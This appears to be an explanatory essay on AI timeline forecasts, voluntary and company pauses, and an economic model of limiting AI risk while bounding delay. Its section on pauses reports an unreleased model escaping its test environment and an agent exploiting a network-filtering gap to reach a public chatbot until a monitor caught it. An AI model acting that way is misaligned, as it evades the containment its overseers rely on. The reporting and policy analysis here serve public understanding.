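### How good have the forecasts been?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described how AI might automate AI research and overtake people during 2027. The group later checked its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). It found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate it raised to about 75% in July. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

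The group's forecasts then moved the other way:

| 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | Little change |
| November | All the forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 |

The April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) came from faster progress on coding tasks than the forecasters had expected. In August, they were somewhat more confident because they had better methods (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Three months later, their forecast had changed substantially.

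The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. The speedup put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the original scenario, although measured progress had been behind the scenario in July.

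METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times the historical pace. One of the most alarming forecasts of 2026 depends heavily on this estimate, but the public cannot see most of the evidence behind it. The forecasters' other methods gave similar dates, mostly between early 2027 and mid-2028, but several of those methods rely on companies' own reports of how much AI helps their staff.

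Forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on a set of competition-style mathematics problems. They expected a top score of about 13% by June 2022, but the best model reached 50%.

Most technology forecasts are weakest on dates, and governments can rely less on predicted dates by writing rules that take effect when a specified event happens. Xavier suggests "if-then" triggers, such as requiring outside review once a model shows a certain ability. METR's finding on the July models shows how this can go wrong, since the company and its reviewer could not agree on whether a threshold had been crossed.

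### Promising to stop, and stopping

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. More than 30,000 people signed it. In October 2025 the institute organised a much stricter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at essentially all mental tasks.

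Companies have also made promises. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic unsafe cited that decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

OpenAI has paused training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was pausing some advanced training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to look up information without open internet access used a gap in the network filtering to reach a public chatbot. An automatic monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and staff learned of it three minutes later,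 according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, but kept ChatGPT running for customers.

| | Who had to stop | Who would check | When it would end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Every laboratory | Left open | After at least six months | No leading laboratory stopped |
| 2025 statement | Everyone | Left open | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Work continued |
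| Anthropic's 2023 promise | Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic | When its safeguards caught up | Withdrawn in 2026 |
| OpenAI's 2026 pauses | OpenAI | OpenAI | When it was confident in new safeguards | About two weeks, then 11 days |

AI meets one of the conditions that helped earlier moratoria succeed. Only a few companies can train the strongest models, and they need huge data centres, which are hard to hide. But the scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 shared funders and journals that could punish anyone who broke the pause. AI companies compete for the same customers, so having only a few of them helps less, because each gains by continuing while the others stop.

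Outsiders could probably check that a large data centre has stopped training more easily than they could judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough to start again. OpenAI had a clear condition for resuming, confidence in "additional safeguards", but it decided for itself whether it had met that condition. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again. OpenAI's pauses were more like closing a laboratory after a leak than like the 1974 moratorium, because they fixed a particular fault and did not bind anyone else.

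They do show that a company under heavy commercial pressure can stop for a short time. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". By mid-November customers were using GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic froze part of its training too, and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

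In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress across the industry. Amodei argued that companies should admit outside evaluators, then agree on limits with other companies in democracies, and finally seek agreement with countries such as China. He thinks the 2023 letter came too early, because studying the models of that time to learn about today's risks would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. This is an argument about learning by doing, since researchers could not study dangerous behaviour until a model was capable of it.

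In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes the risks worse but does not think the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require outside audits and set speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

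The US government prefers voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

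### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

If a full stop is unrealistic, a government might slow AI just enough to keep the danger low without letting a rival overtake it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a November 2026 paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines whether a government can do both. Most of the numbers in its scenario come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, so they serve only to illustrate the reasoning.

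The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it can outdo top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. A company divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable, and researching safety. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

Safety research builds up knowledge, S, that protects every later model. The danger per month is

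(danger of having the current model + danger of improving it) × e^(−S)

The second danger is larger when the company improves its models faster. Each time S rises by about 0.69, the total danger halves.

A regulator promises that the combined danger from three leading companies will never exceed about 0.05 a month, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster in a month. It also promises that no level of AI ability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

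Without any safety knowledge, having the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Meeting the limit takes S = 4.05. If the company spent all its computing power on safety, S would grow by about 0.236 a month, so the company would need at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). It could therefore still succeed if safety research were somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes, but if it were less than 57% as productive (17.2 ÷ 30), no rule could keep both promises.

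Li Gan then looks for a plan that would work. The company spends the first year only on safety research. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat its original development programme with one eighth of it instead of half, and put the rest into more safety research.

This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers would get no service for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If safety research were as productive as the scenario assumes, seven and a half months of learning would be enough, and customers could lose as little as about 4%.

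An earlier pause usually does more good, because there is more danger left to reduce. A month of delay at the start of the period lowers the total risk, but a month of delay after about month 16 raises it. By then the existing model is so dangerous that keeping it around adds more risk than researchers can remove by studying it. Pausing later is better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and much of what researchers learn early stops applying. When Li Gan assumes both, the best time for a year-long pause moves from the start to month nine, but this lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

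A monthly limit can also sound safer than it is. If the three companies stayed right at the limit for a year, the chance of disaster would be about 45%. The plan keeps that chance to 8% only because the danger stays well below the limit until the end.

The most important unknown is how much safety research reduces risk, and nobody has measured it. Li Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Other forecasts start much lower, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. A lower starting risk does not change the 57% and 69% figures if the regulator lowers the limit in proportion.

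The plan also depends on early lessons still applying to later models. If half of that knowledge stopped applying as models improved, even the scenario's assumed productivity would not be enough. The model also assumes that companies obey, that they keep getting more computing power during the delay, that a rival only sets the deadline, and that the danger ends once AI can outdo the experts.

A ceiling on danger is hard to enforce because assessors must estimate the danger itself. Rules on computing power are easier to check, as is Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 25% of their computing power for published safety research and 70% for customers. Such a rule would still depend on companies labelling their work honestly, and it would fix the pace of development but leave the level of danger uncertain.

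### Paying for safety and defence

Steering is the easiest of the general tools to use, because grants can speed up protective research without every company or country agreeing. But this research is small compared with the AI industry. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory found that only about 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. In 2025 the analyst Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical problems.

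These figures predate the companies' changes in 2026, and few companies say how much they spend. Their promises are not always reliable. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team within a year.

Spending more on safety may also speed up learning less than expected. In Li Gan's scenario, half of what a company learns about safety requires no extra spending, for example what it learns from watching its models at work, and extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Raising safety's share from 5% to 25% would then speed up learning by only about 60%. This result rests on modelling assumptions, but it suggests that a company cannot quickly make up for a late start.

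Safety research can also speed up AI. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. The method trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI then used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable in general, so a company can report progress on safety without doing any specific safety work.

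Amodei thinks a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Li Gan's comparisons leave out such side effects, so they may make safety spending look better than it is. These side effects vary between projects, though. Better locks on a data centre, for example, do little to make a model more capable.

AI can also strengthen defences directly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. It released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards. This gave defenders about two months' head start, a small-scale example of differential technology development. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) found that the model was a real advance in exploiting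 software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The head start was therefore probably more useful for showing which known flaws were urgent than for finding new ones.

### The case against slowing down

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose that delaying AI by a year led to 6 million more deaths, about a tenth of the world's annual deaths. The delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by more than 0.075 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed one person in ten, the reduction would have to exceed 0.75 points.

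Many people who favour slowing AI expect a much bigger reduction than that, so lost benefits are unlikely to change their minds. The better objection is that a delay might not reduce the risk at all. If safety research is unproductive, people would face the danger of existing models for longer and learn little. If careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will have the most powerful models. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival.

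This is a strong argument against one country stopping for a long time, but a much weaker one against a two-week pause. It is also weaker if the lead is not secure. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an AI that replaces researchers, and perhaps the model itself. In that case, racing ahead would help China too. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, partly to avoid one side stopping alone.

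Governments have only begun to work on such an agreement. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to warn each other of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

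UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Countries took ten years to turn the voluntary moratorium on dumping radioactive waste into a ban, and that problem was easier because each country that stopped dumping helped even if others continued.

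The United States and China have made a smaller start. Condon reported that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about the dangers of AI, and Amodei has welcomed a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. A hotline can keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not let either check what the other is training, which both would need to do before agreeing to slow down.
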